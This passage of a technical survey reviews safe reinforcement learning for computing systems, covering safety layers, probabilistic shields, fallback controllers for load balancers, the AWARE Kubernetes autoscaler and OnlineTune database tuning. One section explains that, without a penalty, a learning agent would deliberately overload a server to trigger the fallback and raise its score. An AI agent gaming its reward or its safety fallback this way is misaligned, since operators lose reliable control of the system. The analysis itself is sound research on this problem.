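a* = μ(s) − λ × g(s), with λ = max(0, [c(s) + g(s) · μ(s) − C] ÷ [g(s) · g(s)])

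When the predicted value is within the limit, λ is zero and the action doesn't change. Otherwise, the formula gives the nearest action whose predicted value equals the limit.

Suppose the ticket program's latency is 400 milliseconds and the limit is 500. The agent proposes removing three processor cores from the program, and the network estimates that each core removed adds 50 milliseconds. The predicted latency is 550, which is 50 over the limit, so λ = 50 ÷ 50² = 0.02. The correction is 0.02 × 50 = 1, so the agent removes two cores instead of three.

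The formula is quick to compute, but it assumes that at most one limit needs a correction at a time and that an action's effect is proportional to its size. Latency often breaks the second assumption by rising sharply as a server nears capacity. If each core actually added 70 milliseconds, the corrected action would bring latency to 540 milliseconds, over the limit, even though the safety layer allowed it.

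Dalal and colleagues tested the layer in four simulated tasks, in which an agent had to keep a ball inside a region or steer a spaceship without getting too close to the walls. Agents with the layer never broke a limit during training, while agents that had only penalties did. But the layer first needed data, which the researchers collected by taking random actions in the simulator and ending an episode whenever an action broke a limit. An operator of a live system would have to use existing logs, which contain few dangerous actions if administrators have been careful. The closest comparison in a computing system is SafeSlice's latency filter, covered earlier.

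### When permitted actions add up

Even if a filter is right to allow each individual action, the actions can also cause too much harm in total. If each of the 576 random actions a day had a one in 10,000 chance of crashing a server, it might be reasonable to allow any one of them, but together they would cause about 21 crashes a year.

A traditional shield avoids this by blocking every action that could lead to a bad outcome, however unlikely. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) note in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that this may block most actions. A common compromise allows an action if its risk is within a set multiple of the safest action's risk, but they show that this rule does not keep total risk within a limit.

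For example, suppose the ticket shop moves its database in two stages and wants at most a 10% chance of losing data. Each stage has a careful method with a 1% risk and a fast method with a 6% risk. A filter that allows up to ten times the lowest risk permits the fast method in both stages. If the agent uses it twice, the total risk is 1 − 0.94 × 0.94 = 11.6%. Using it only once would keep the risk under 10%. The filter should therefore allow the fast method in the second stage only if the agent used the careful method in the first, but VMware's filters take only the proposed action and the predicted observation as input.

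Heck and colleagues prove that even a shield that remembers past actions cannot both guarantee a limit on the probability of harm and leave every safe policy alone. Suppose half of all days are quiet and half are busy, and the limit on crashes is 50%. On any day, the agent can take an action that is certain to cause a crash. A policy that takes this action on only one kind of day is within the limit, but a policy that takes it every day is not. On a quiet day, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on a busy one. To guarantee the limit, it has to block the action on at least one kind of day, so it interferes with the safe policy that takes the action only on that kind of day.

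Designers therefore have to trade off the strength of the safety guarantee, the number of permitted actions and the amount of storage. Heck and colleagues' pessimistic shield uses worst-case assumptions about situations it cannot observe, and in their experiments it allowed no more actions than a traditional shield. Their optimistic shield uses best-case assumptions and blocks only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its safety guarantee is weaker. A third method builds up a set of permitted actions case by case while the agent runs. It keeps the full guarantee and allows many more actions than the pessimistic shield, but it may have to store a very large number of cases. All of these shields need a model that gives the probability of each outcome, and VMware's manager would have to estimate those probabilities from its own records. Vilcu and colleagues' action budgets could offer a cruder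 safeguard without such a model, if they cap how many risky actions the agent may take in a day.

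## A load balancer that hands control to a simple rule

Mao and colleagues let their agent take any action until the system becomes unsafe, and then a simple rule takes control until the system has recovered. Their design checks the state of the system, whereas VMware's filters check every action before the system carries it out. They tested the design on a load balancer, a program that decides which server handles each request.

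### How duplicate requests create a permanent backlog

A server can slow down because other programs compete for its hardware or because a part is faulty. To protect customers from slow servers, load balancers often set a timeout for each request. If the first server hasn't answered by then, the load balancer sends a duplicate to another server that holds the same data, and the customer gets whichever answer comes first.

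For each request, Mao and colleagues' agent chooses a server and one of seven timeouts, from 5 to 50 milliseconds. It observes each server's queue length and which servers already have a copy of the request.

Duplicate requests reduce waiting when servers have spare capacity, but they add work. Suppose the ticket shop runs eight replicas, which together can serve 400 requests a second, and 240 arrive each second. As in Mao and colleagues' simulation, a server finishes its copy of a request even if another server has already answered.

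| Share of requests duplicated | Work arriving per second | Change in an existing backlog per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | −160 |
| Half | 360 | −40 |
| Two thirds | 400 | 0 |
| All | 480 | +80 |

While queues are short, few requests reach the timeout. But once about 20 requests are waiting, a new one waits roughly 50 milliseconds, so nearly every request is duplicated even with the longest timeout. The backlog then grows by 80 requests a second, which makes further timeouts even more certain. After ten minutes, 48,000 requests are waiting, although customers' own requests need only 60% of the shop's capacity.

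The shop could clear this backlog in five minutes by turning duplicates off. Mao and colleagues don't list that option among the agent's timeouts, so their agent probably couldn't escape a backlog like this on its own.

### The safety condition, the fallback and the penalty

The safety condition is that every server has fewer than 100 requests in its queue. Mao and colleagues would ideally check whether, in the long run, work arrives faster than the servers can finish it, but the load balancer can't measure that directly. If work does arrive faster, some queue will eventually reach 100 requests.

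When that happens, the fallback controller takes over. It sends each new request to the server with the shortest queue and never sends duplicates. It stays in control until every queue is empty, so the agent doesn't get control back while a queue still holds 99 requests. OnSlicing, described earlier, also hands control to a rule, but does so when it predicts a violation. AWARE, the subject of the next section, uses a rule-based controller before online training starts.

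The last addition is a penalty for every second that the fallback is in control. The agent's objective becomes

minimize over π: Σ (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) × Mᵢ + β × Σ (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) × Fᵢ

where tᵢ is the time of action i, Mᵢ is the number of unfinished requests, and Fᵢ is 1 if the fallback is in control and 0 otherwise. The first sum is the total response time, because every unfinished request adds one second of waiting per second. The penalty factor β is 500, so a second under the fallback counts as much as having 500 more unfinished requests for that second.

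Without this penalty, the agent would learn to trigger the fallback. An untrained policy is worse than the fallback, so the agent could improve its score fastest by overloading a server and letting the fallback take over. The invented figures below compare three ways to spend a minute.

| Behaviour | Average unfinished requests | Seconds under the fallback | Total without penalty | Total with penalty |
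|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act at random | 300 | 0 | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Overload a server on purpose | 120 | 40 | 7,200 | 27,200 |
| Follow a well-trained policy | 60 | 0 | 3,600 | 3,600 |

A well-trained policy has the lowest total even without the penalty. But the agent improves its policy in small steps, and a slightly better policy would still score worse than the fallback, so the agent can get stuck overloading servers. The penalty makes overloading a server worse than acting at random, which gives the agent a reason to keep control and improve.

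### Three sudden changes of workload

Mao and colleagues simulated ten servers of unequal speed, the fastest up to seven times as fast as the slowest. While the agent kept learning, they changed the workload three times without warning:

- they made small requests more common
- they doubled the rate at which requests arrived
- they shuffled the speeds of the servers

After every change in workload, the agent's policy soon broke the safety condition and the fallback took over. The longest queue stayed below 300 requests, and response times stayed below the service's target of 100 milliseconds. The agent then gradually learned a policy that suited the new workload.

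The fallback therefore limited the harm from each violation but didn't prevent violations. Mao and colleagues don't count them or report how long the fallback was in control. Queues also went well past the threshold of 100, possibly because timeouts already running when the fallback took over could still produce duplicates. An operator who needs queues to stay below 100 would have to set the threshold lower.

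Without the fallback, the system collapsed within the first 1% of the experiment. The agent sent too many duplicates and chose servers badly, and response times grew without limit. An agent with the fallback still broke the safety condition regularly in this early period, but it recovered each time and could keep learning.

Mao and colleagues write in the main text that response times in this period stayed below 100 milliseconds, but in the appendix they make the slightly weaker claim that response times "rarely" exceeded that level. These response times are also averages, so some customers may have waited much longer.

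After the agent had adapted, its response times were 9.8% lower than the best fixed rule's on the first workload and 11.5% lower on the third. Under the heavier load, it sent fewer duplicates and waited longer before sending them. These figures leave out the learning period, so they don't show whether customers were better off overall. Mao and colleagues' claim that the agent never performs worse than the fallback can't be true at every moment, because the fallback takes over only after the agent has built up a queue that the fallback might have avoided.

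The agent also has to start exploring again when the workload changes. If the fallback takes over after at least 500,000 actions without a takeover, the training algorithm increases the agent's bonus for varied actions, and raises it further with each violation. The bonus then shrinks gradually so that the policy can settle. Exploration can also cause violations. Mao and colleagues expect that other applications would need different rules for adjusting exploration.

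### Does the restriction rule out the best policy?

An agent that has to avoid certain states might miss the best policy. Mao and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the best policy has zero probability of ever entering an unsafe state. They consider a restricted version of the problem in which unsafe states are inescapable and carry an infinite penalty. The restriction doesn't affect the best policy and can't improve any other, so the same policy is best for both problems.

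The simulated load balancer doesn't meet this condition. Requests arrive at random, so 991 of them could arrive before any server finishes one, though the chance is tiny. Ten queues of 99 hold only 990 requests, so at least one queue would then reach 100, whatever the agent does. Every policy therefore has an infinite expected cost in the restricted problem, and the theorem doesn't show which one is best.

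The agent also doesn't train on the restricted problem. The fallback lets the system leave unsafe states, and the penalty is finite. If a takeover lasts two seconds, the penalty is 2 × 500 = 1,000. A riskier policy that averages five fewer unfinished requests offsets this in 200 seconds. If takeovers happen less than once every 200 seconds, the agent may learn the riskier policy, as with any fixed penalty.

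The best policy might even require long queues. A server seven times as fast as another can clear 100 requests in the time the slower one takes to clear about 14. Letting the fast server's queue grow past 100 during a busy period could make sense, but the safety condition sets the same limit for every server.

### When the fallback isn't enough

The fallback can empty the queues only if requests arrive more slowly than the servers can process them. It coped when Mao and colleagues doubled the arrival rate, so the simulated servers must have had enough capacity. Three replicas would not give the ticket shop enough capacity at noon, so its backlog would keep growing even with duplicates off and the queues perfectly balanced. The agent would receive the penalty every second for a shortage it couldn't fix. The shop would have to add replicas or turn customers away.

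A fallback also works only if the system can recover from the agent's mistakes. Mao and colleagues recommend their method for systems that behave like queues, where the effect of an action fades over time. A fallback cannot restore a database once its last copy is deleted, so a shield or filter has to block the deletion beforehand.

Frequent takeovers slow learning too. Mao and colleagues use a training algorithm that can learn only from the agent's own actions, so it discards the data collected while the fallback is in control.

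### Remembering earlier workloads

Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems*, studied the same problem with traffic recorded from a company's production servers. Their simulated load balancer always uses the shortest queue. The agent sets only the timeout, once every half second, and can choose to send no duplicates. The fallback turns duplicates off when any queue exceeds 50 requests and returns control to the agent when every queue has fewer than three.

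Without the fallback, latency during learning was up to ten times as high as the worst latency with it. In some runs, the agent never learned to control the queues, which grew beyond tens of thousands of requests. This agent could have cleared them by turning duplicates off, but the queues grew so quickly that it kept reaching unfamiliar states before it could learn to do so. The collapse in Mao and colleagues' experiment was therefore probably not caused only by that agent's limited choice of timeouts.

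Hamadanian and colleagues add no penalty for triggering the fallback. Their agent has less reason to trigger it deliberately, because it can get the same result by choosing to send no duplicates.

An agent that adapts to a new workload also tends to forget how to handle earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Training changes the whole neural network, including the parts that worked well before. If the ticket shop's agent spent a week learning to handle a big sale, it might have to relearn ordinary traffic afterwards, which would mean more exploration and more takeovers.

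Hamadanian and colleagues avoid this by training a separate policy for each type of workload. A classifier recognizes the workload from the arrival rate and size of the requests, and the agent explores only when the workload is new. This avoids repeating a long learning process, since learning one workload took about 728,000 decisions, or just over four days of simulated operation. On one recording in which the workload changed slowly, tail latency (the delay for the slowest requests) was 22% lower on average than with a single policy. Both versions had the fallback, so the improvement came from the separate policies.

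They also designed a fallback for video streaming, where the agent chooses the picture quality and the main danger is that playback stops. At first, the agent has control only when the viewer's device has plenty of video stored, and a simple rule takes over when the stored video runs low. As training continues, the agent is allowed to keep control with less and less video stored.

This protects viewers, but the agent gets no practice at handling moments when little video is stored. Hamadanian and colleagues therefore give it a reading lower than the true one, so that it can practise for an emergency while the viewer is safe. The agent avoided the long interruptions that an unprotected agent caused early in training, and its final performance was just as good. The method works because the amount of stored video follows a simple formula. Simulating an overloaded server while the real one is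 running normally would be much harder.

Separate policies are less useful when workloads blend into each other. *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments* (Hamadanian, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2024) introduces LCPO, which trains a single policy. LCPO keeps a sample of past situations and picks out those that differ clearly from the current workload. It then updates the policy to improve it for current traffic, with the constraint that the policy's choices in those older situations stay almost the same.

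On one recorded workload, LCPO's tail latency was between 1,048 and 1,076 milliseconds, depending on how different a past situation had to be from the current one. Tail latency was 1,716 milliseconds with an ordinary learning algorithm and 984 milliseconds with the best policy trained in advance on all the traffic. On a second workload, LCPO performed about as well as the ordinary algorithm.

These results leave out the first 3.5 million decisions, which would take about 20 days at one decision every half second. They show that LCPO can reduce forgetting, but they don't show how much harm it causes while learning.

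### A fallback with a proof of stability

In *Intervention-Assisted Policy Gradient Methods for Online Stochastic Queuing Network Optimization*, Wigmore, Shrader and Modiano (2024) prove that a fallback can keep queues under control no matter how bad the learned policy is. Their agent decides which data packets to send over which links of a simulated network. When the total backlog passes a threshold, a well-understood rule makes the decisions instead. In networks where only one link can transmit at a time, this rule picks the link with the largest product of queue length and capacity.

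The proof relies on two facts. Below the threshold, even the worst policy can add only a limited amount to the backlog in each step, because the number of arriving packets is limited. Above the threshold, the rule reduces the backlog on average once the backlog is large enough. The long-run average backlog is therefore finite.

A finite average can still be very large, so this doesn't guarantee any particular response time. The proof also assumes that the rule can handle the pattern of arrivals and that this pattern stays the same, so it doesn't cover sudden changes like those in Mao and colleagues' experiment.

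To set the threshold, Wigmore and colleagues first run the rule alone and estimate the level above which it reliably reduces the backlog. In a network with four users, that level was 22 packets. They can raise the threshold as the agent improves, but raising it too fast could let the backlog grow out of control before the agent has learned to handle longer queues.

They tested four networks. Without a fallback, two learning algorithms let queues grow without limit in three of them, while even random actions could keep the fourth stable. With the fallback, the better of their two algorithms needed about 100,000 steps in the simpler networks and 300,000 in the harder ones before its recent performance beat the rule's. By the end, its average backlog over the whole run was also lower than the rule's in every network. Because that average includes the learning period, this is stronger evidence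 than Mao and colleagues provide that the gains from learning can outweigh the losses during it.

Wigmore and colleagues don't penalize takeovers either. They leave the fallback's actions out of the policy update but include their results when estimating the long-run cost of the agent's own actions. Their agent still learned to beat the fallback, so the problem Mao and colleagues describe isn't inevitable. One likely reason is that their fallback returns control as soon as the backlog falls to the threshold, so triggering it deliberately would keep the backlog high, whereas Mao and colleagues' fallback empties every queue.

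In *Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces*, Pavse, Zurek and colleagues (2023) try to manage without a fallback. They argue that agents lose control of queues partly because random arrivals hide the effects of their actions. An agent may serve the right queue and still see it grow because a new job arrived at the same moment. Neural networks also make poor predictions for queues much longer than any in their training data. The researchers therefore penalize the agent whenever the queues grow, which discourages harmful actions sooner, and compress large queue lengths before the network processes them.

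Their method did well in their own tests and doesn't require a rule that is known to be safe. But a modified version was one of the two algorithms that failed in three of Wigmore and colleagues' networks. A penalty for growing queues only encourages the agent to keep them short, while a fallback takes control when the agent fails to do so.

Another option is to remove some bad actions in advance. In *QGym* (2024), a benchmark for controlling queues, the standard PPO algorithm failed to keep queues stable in every setting. It learned effective policies once the researchers prevented it from leaving a server idle while work was waiting. Simple rules still did better in larger networks, such as a model of a hospital.

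A fallback may remain necessary even when the agent rarely triggers it. *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems* (2026) describes a learned scheduler for neural-network jobs, some of which must never miss a deadline. The system tests each proposed piece of the schedule before running it and uses a precomputed safe schedule if the test fails. The trained scheduler seldom needed this fallback, but removing it meant the system could no longer guarantee that those jobs would meet their deadlines.

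## AWARE: a Kubernetes autoscaler that first learns from a rule-based one

A fallback controller limits the damage from an untrained agent, but only after the agent has caused some. AWARE, an autoscaler for Kubernetes, does not let its agent control scaling until the agent has learned from a rule-based autoscaler. Before designing AWARE, Qiu and colleagues measured the harm that FIRM, the agent from the first section, caused by learning without this protection.

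The rule-based autoscaler, which combined Kubernetes' HPA and VPA, had about five SLO violations per 100 episodes. If it kept to that rate throughout, FIRM's totals were roughly as follows:

| Episodes | FIRM's violations as a multiple of the rule's | FIRM's violations | The rule's violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 56.1 | 280 | 5 |
| 101–200 | 22.2 | 110 | 5 |
| 201–300 | 12.7 | 65 | 5 |
| 301–400 | 10.1 | 50 | 5 |

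In total, FIRM had about 505 violations and the rule had about 20. More than half of FIRM's came in the first 100 episodes. The multiples are large partly because the rule had few violations. Each episode has 100 decisions, so if each decision led to at most one violation, FIRM's rate in the first 100 episodes was 2.8% and the rule's was 0.05%.

Qiu and colleagues blame most of the violations on allocating too little, and mention repeated scaling up and down as another fault of badly trained policies. But processor use was about a third lower than under the rule-based autoscaler, and too little capacity would have raised it, so this can't be the whole explanation. In their conference slides, they attribute the low utilization to allocating too much and the violations to poor rescaling when the workload changed. FIRM apparently allocated too much at some times and too little at others.

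### How FIRM originally learned

Qiu, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *FIRM*, designed the agent for applications made up of many small services that call one another. When requests take too long, FIRM identifies the services causing the delay, and the agent changes their limits on processor time, memory bandwidth, cache, disk and network. Each limit has a fixed minimum and maximum, and if a machine can't supply the amount requested, FIRM starts another replica instead. These checks prevent impossible allocations, but the agent can still give a service too few resources.

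Ordinary traffic might not produce every kind of problem during training, so Qiu and colleagues deliberately overloaded processors, delayed network packets and kept disks busy on a test cluster. The first policies couldn't bring response times back down, and the agent had little data to learn from because so many requests failed. The researchers therefore cut the early episodes short and reset the system, which an operator can't do with a live service.

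For the first 900 episodes, FIRM was no quicker at ending violations than Kubernetes' autoscaler. By about episode 2,500 it was better, and in tests of the finished agent, Kubernetes' autoscaler had up to 16 times as many violations as FIRM. An operator may well want the trained agent, but would have to get through the training first, and it's hard to tell how long that would take. The paper puts 1,000 episodes at about 30 minutes, but at 300 one-second steps each, they would last 83 hours.

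### Handing control to the agent

At first, the HPA and VPA set the number and size of the replicas, and a database records every state, action and reward. The agent trains on this record, and none of its own actions reach the service. Qiu and colleagues call this bootstrapping, and operators can switch it off to let the agent learn on the live service from the start.

| Stage | What controls the service | When the stage ends |
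|---|---|---|
| Offline training | The HPA and VPA | The average reward reaches 130 per episode |
| Online training | The agent, which explores and keeps learning | The average reward is high enough and steady enough |
| Serving | The agent, with its policy frozen | The average reward falls too low or varies too much, which restarts online training |

The rule earned a reward of about 130 per episode, so reaching the first threshold is meant to show that the agent performs as well as the rule. AWARE uses the reward formula from the first section, which adds a score for speed to a score for keeping resources busy. With two resources and α set to one half, the highest possible total is 200. A service that always answers on time with processor and memory both 30% busy earns 130.

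But the slow, fully busy service in the first section's example would earn 150, so an agent that missed its SLO at every step could qualify to take control. A separate limit on violations would prevent this for any value of α, which Qiu and colleagues don't report.

The paper is also unclear about whose reward AWARE compares with the threshold. Qiu and colleagues write that the agent takes over once it has trained to the rule's level. In their published procedure, however, AWARE averages the reward over recent episodes in the database, and during offline training the rule controls all of those episodes. The average would then measure the rule's performance, no matter what the agent had learned. To judge the agent, AWARE would have to estimate the reward the agent would have earned if it had been in control, and the paper doesn't describe such an estimate.

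When Qiu and colleagues raised the threshold above 130 in sensitivity tests, offline training never ended, because the measured reward never got that high. This would happen if AWARE were measuring the rule's reward, although an agent that stayed close to the rule's actions might also have stalled at 130. With lower thresholds, the agent took over earlier and early performance was worse. A threshold of zero gave nearly the same results as no bootstrapping.

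An operator would therefore have to set the threshold close to what the rule earns, which differs between applications. If the rule earns 110 on one service, a threshold of 130 could prevent the agent from ever taking over. If the rule earns 160 on another, the same threshold could let the agent take over while still clearly worse than the rule. In the slides, Qiu and colleagues say they calculate the thresholds from the operator's SLOs, but they don't show how.

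### Learning from a record without acting

FIRM and AWARE use DDPG, an algorithm with two neural networks. One, the critic, estimates the long-run reward that will follow an action, and the other learns to choose the actions with the highest estimates. If an agent learns only from a record of past actions, the critic's estimates can be badly wrong for actions missing from that record, and the agent may choose those actions because their estimates are too high.

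Suppose the rule has always run between five and eight replicas when the ticket shop is busy at noon. With invented figures, the critic's estimates might look like this:

| Replicas at noon | In the record? | Actual long-run reward | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Yes | 150 | 148 |
| 5 | Yes | 110 | 112 |
| 1 | No | 20 | 170 |

The agent would choose one replica. On a live system, the queue would then grow and the agent would correct its estimate, but offline training provides no such feedback. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this extrapolation error. The agent is especially vulnerable to it because it looks for the highest estimate, which is often too high.

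They tested DDPG on a simulated hopping robot. In one experiment, two agents learned from the same data, but only one controlled the robot. The other performed much worse in every trial. In another experiment, an agent learned from a million steps recorded while an expert policy controlled the robot. It soon began choosing actions the expert never took and failed to learn the task.

Fujimoto and colleagues train a third network, a generative model, to propose actions that resemble those recorded in similar situations. The critic then picks the best proposal. At the ticket shop at noon, it would choose between roughly five and eight replicas, so its mistake about running only one would do no harm. AWARE uses the same kind of model during offline training.

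Fujimoto and colleagues also prove that a simple version of their method produces a policy at least as good as the one that generated the record. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that an action taken in a given state always has the same result. A cluster with unpredictable traffic doesn't meet those conditions.

Staying close to the record also limits what the agent can learn. The HPA usually takes the same action for the same readings, so the record may contain only one action for each situation. The agent then can't learn from the record whether a different action would have been better, and it can do little more than copy the HPA's rule.

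Most of the improvement must therefore come after the handover. Qiu and colleagues equate a 5-point drop in reward with a 2.6% decrease, which implies that a fully trained agent receives a reward of about 190 per episode. If the agent takes over at 130, it has to gain the other 60 points by experimenting on the live service.

### Recognizing similar applications

A policy that works for one application may do badly on another. When Qiu and colleagues moved trained FIRM agents to different applications, the average reward fell by 45.6%. Retraining, which required the agents to explore again, took about 230 episodes. Even for the same application, a large change in traffic lowered the reward by about 20% and required about 100 episodes of retraining.

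AWARE shortens this period with meta-learning, which trains a model on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. A separate neural network condenses an application's 20 highest-reward episodes so far into 64 numbers. These numbers reflect how traffic varies over time and how strongly performance depends on processor time and memory. The agent receives them along with its usual readings.

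Applications that behave alike get similar numbers, so the agent can reuse what it learned from one on another. For example, it doesn't have to relearn that a program slows down sharply when it runs short of memory. AWARE trains the network and the agent together on a large set of applications. When a new application arrives, the network stays fixed and only the agent continues to learn.

This reduces the number of exploratory actions but doesn't make any of them safer. The network also needs some episodes from the new application before it can describe that application. AWARE gives it only the episodes with the highest rewards, because Qiu and colleagues found that those with low rewards were unhelpful or even harmful.

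### Tests on generated applications

AWARE's main evaluation used synthetic applications, although the paper's title refers to "production cloud systems". Qiu and colleagues wrote a program that generated 1,000 applications by combining 16 building blocks, such as image processing, file compression and database queries. They ran the applications on a cluster of 11 machines, with request patterns recorded on Microsoft's Azure cloud. They used 800 to train the meta-learning network and the other 200 to test how well AWARE adapted.

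Both groups came from the same 16 building blocks, so the test shows how AWARE handles new combinations of them. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that AWARE would still need more training for an application unlike any in the training set.

In each adaptation test, an agent trained on one application was moved to ten others. AWARE adapted 5.5 times as fast as transfer learning. At that speed, the 230 episodes of retraining in the earlier study would fall to about 42, though the two studies used different clusters and applications. When the transfer-learning agent was given extra information about traffic and resource needs, AWARE was still 4.6 times as fast.

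Violations fell in all three of the main tests:

| Test | Alternative to AWARE | Alternative's violations as a multiple of AWARE's |
|---|---|---|
| Training on one application | Agent without bootstrapping | 16.9 |
| Moving to another application | Transfer learning | 7.1 |
| Sudden changes in workload | Agent that never retrains | 3.1 |

AWARE achieved the first result without adding spare capacity. Its processor utilization was 47.5% higher than that of the agent without bootstrapping, and its memory utilization was higher by 39.2% according to the paper and 32.2% according to the slides.

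But the table compares AWARE only with other learning agents. An operator who already runs the HPA and VPA also needs a comparison with those, and Qiu and colleagues give no figure for it. Their bar chart of training results includes the rule-based autoscaler. The chart's scale runs from 0 to 2 and then jumps to 17, which suggests that AWARE and the rule-based autoscaler had violation counts of the same order.

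A rough calculation suggests that AWARE could still have had more violations than the rule. FIRM had about 505 violations in its first 400 episodes, and dividing by 16.9 gives about 30 for AWARE, compared with 20 for the rule. The calculation is inconclusive because it mixes results from different clusters and applications, and because the 16.9 covers the whole period until the agents stopped improving.

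The rule also controlled the service for the first part of AWARE's training, so the 16.9 reflects the rule's performance as well as the agent's. Qiu and colleagues don't report separately how many violations occurred between the handover and the end of training, when the agent was exploring on the live service.

The HPA might have done better with a more cautious setting. Qiu and colleagues measured the highest processor use at which each application still met its SLO and made that the HPA's target. This keeps machines busy but leaves little room for a surge in load. An engineer who cared more about avoiding violations would choose a lower target and pay for the extra capacity.

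### No limit on actions after the handover

Once the agent takes over, AWARE has no budget for violations and no filter to block harmful actions. Qiu and colleagues describe the generative model only as part of offline training. At the ticket shop, the agent could still remove two replicas at noon while exploring.

DDPG explores by adding random noise to its actions. In the published settings, the exploration strength starts at 1 and shrinks by a millionth at a time. If it shrinks once per decision, it is still at 96% of its starting value after 400 episodes, so the agent would keep experimenting long after its first mistakes.

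At the end of each episode, AWARE checks whether the recent average reward has fallen too low or varies too much. It may go up to 100 decisions between checks, whereas the load balancer's fallback takes over as soon as a queue gets too long. If the reward is too low, AWARE restarts online training, which leaves the agent in control and makes it explore again. For high-stakes applications, operators can put the HPA and VPA in charge during retraining.

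Retraining seems to help when the workload changes. Qiu and colleagues tested seven kinds of disruption, such as larger files, bigger database tables and heavier traffic. While AWARE was readjusting, its average reward was only 3.6% below that of an agent already fully trained for the new conditions.

The result also depends on another threshold, set at 5 points of reward. With a smaller value, AWARE retrained constantly and never settled into serving. With larger values, its performance approached that of an agent that never retrains. Lowering the threshold to catch problems sooner therefore causes more exploration on the live service.

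Qiu and colleagues suggest combining AWARE with SOL, the subject of a later section, to protect the agent from bad data and outside interference.

### Later tests and adoption

Su and colleagues, whose language-model autoscaler was described earlier, built their own versions of the FIRM and AWARE agents. They trained both in a simulator, where training cut violations from about 40% to 21%. They then froze the policies and ran them on a real cluster with a 200-millisecond limit on 99th-percentile latency.

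| Agent | Behaviour under bursts of traffic | Average latency in three runs | Highest latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRM | Never changed anything | 163–166 milliseconds | 187 milliseconds |
| AWARE | Made occasional changes | 167–280 milliseconds | 556 milliseconds |

In Su and colleagues' test, FIRM stayed within the limit by doing nothing, while AWARE's agent sometimes went far over it. This is stronger evidence against training in a simplified simulator than against AWARE's safeguards, because the agent didn't learn from a rule-based autoscaler's record or retrain when its performance dropped. Each run also lasted only two minutes.

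Their version of AWARE used PPO instead of DDPG. The controller in the code that Qiu and colleagues released also uses PPO, and that code includes DDPG only as part of the older FIRM system. The difference matters because PPO needs data from its own policy, so it can't learn directly from the rule-based autoscaler's record. Qiu and colleagues point this out in the paper and suggest building a simulator from the record instead.

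The instructions for the released controller also use "bootstrapping" differently. Qiu's *RL-based Multi-dimensional Autoscaling* uses it to mean loading a previously saved policy, and includes no step for training on the HPA's and VPA's decisions. Anyone checking the 16.9 figure would probably have to write the code for that step themselves.

AWARE also needs Kubernetes to change the number and size of replicas together. The HPA and VPA work independently and can undermine each other. If the HPA adds replicas because processors are busy, each replica has less to do, so the VPA makes them smaller. The application can end up with many tiny replicas. Qiu and colleagues therefore built a combined autoscaler that can follow either a rule or a learned agent.

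Kubernetes' *AEP-5342* proposes adding this autoscaler to the project. It lists reinforcement learning as a use for the design but covers only the framework, so users would have to supply a learned controller themselves. In *Add a multi-dimensional pod autoscaler*, the developer davidspek later revived a request to merge the code, and the request was still open in March 2025.

AWARE is part of Qiu's (2024) dissertation, *Cloud Systems Management with Efficient and Robust Online Learning*. Qiu acknowledges that machine learning still falls short at managing computer systems, especially in production clouds. A study with IBM found that models can fail there because real conditions violate their designers' assumptions.

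## OnlineTune: changing a live database's settings without slowing it down

Like AWARE, OnlineTune learns by experimenting on the running system, in this case a database. But it tries only configurations it predicts will perform at least as well as a trusted default, whereas AWARE's agent can try any change once it takes control. Zhang, Tan and colleagues at Peking University and Alibaba, a different team from the one behind RLScale-Bench, describe OnlineTune in *Towards Dynamic and Safe Configuration Tuning for Cloud Databases* (2022).

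### What a bad setting can do

A database has dozens or even hundreds of configuration settings, which control things like how much memory it uses for caching and how many queries run at once. Every query depends on them, so one bad value can slow the whole service.

Suppose the ticket shop's database holds 18 GB of data on a server with 16 GB of memory. With a 128 MB cache, most queries read from disk. A 13 GB cache is much faster, but if the cache and the database's other buffers add up to more than 16 GB, the server may hang. Some settings take effect only after a restart, which interrupts the service. Some combinations of settings also stop the database from starting again.

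### Why most tuners work on a copy

An automatic tuner usually starts by copying the database. It applies a configuration to the copy, replays recorded queries, measures the performance and uses the result to choose the next configuration. OtterTune chooses configurations with Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of how settings affect performance and uses it to pick promising ones to try. CDBTune and QTune use reinforcement learning. CDBTune's agent reads the database's internal measurements and chooses a value for every setting, using the same DDPG algorithm as FIRM. QTune's agent also takes the queries into account.

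These tuners can find very good configurations. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report that CDBTune+, an extended version of CDBTune, significantly outperformed human experts on cloud databases. But when Zhang and colleagues ran OtterTune and CDBTune on TPC-C, a standard benchmark that simulates order processing, 50% to 70% of the configurations tried were worse than the default. Tuning also hung the system twice by allocating more memory than the machine had.

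*GPTuner* (2023), which uses a language model to read database manuals, also works on a copy of the database, because a crash there harms no customers. Few tuners have any other protection. *Automatic Configuration Tuning on Cloud Database* (Zhang and Babar, 2024) compares 18 tuners, six of which use reinforcement learning. Only OnlineTune and RelM, which guards against running out of memory, address safety, and neither uses reinforcement learning.

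However, testing settings on a copy cannot show which will be safe later, because the queries and the data change. Zhang and colleagues took the best configurations from their TPC-C experiment and gradually changed the mix of transactions. The configurations beat the default at first but were worse after 75 minutes. In another run, the amount of data almost tripled in 33 hours. Copies are also expensive, because the customer has to pay for a second database, load it with data and, for privacy, keep it in their own cloud environment.

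### Trying only what should beat the default

OnlineTune chooses a new configuration every three minutes. Writing θₜ for the configuration at step t, cₜ for the current workload and data, and f for performance, the problem is

maximize over θₜ: f(θₜ, cₜ)  subject to  f(θₜ, cₜ) ≥ τ

where τ is the performance that the default configuration would achieve under the same conditions. A configuration is therefore unsafe if it performs worse than the default. The limit applies at every step, so this is the strict per-step safety described in the first section.

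OnlineTune uses contextual Bayesian optimization, a one-step relative of reinforcement learning. It learns by trial and error and takes the current situation into account, but it treats each trial as separate and doesn't plan for delayed effects. For example, a larger cache may help only once it has filled up. A reinforcement-learning agent could learn to wait for that benefit, while OnlineTune judges the change by its first three minutes.

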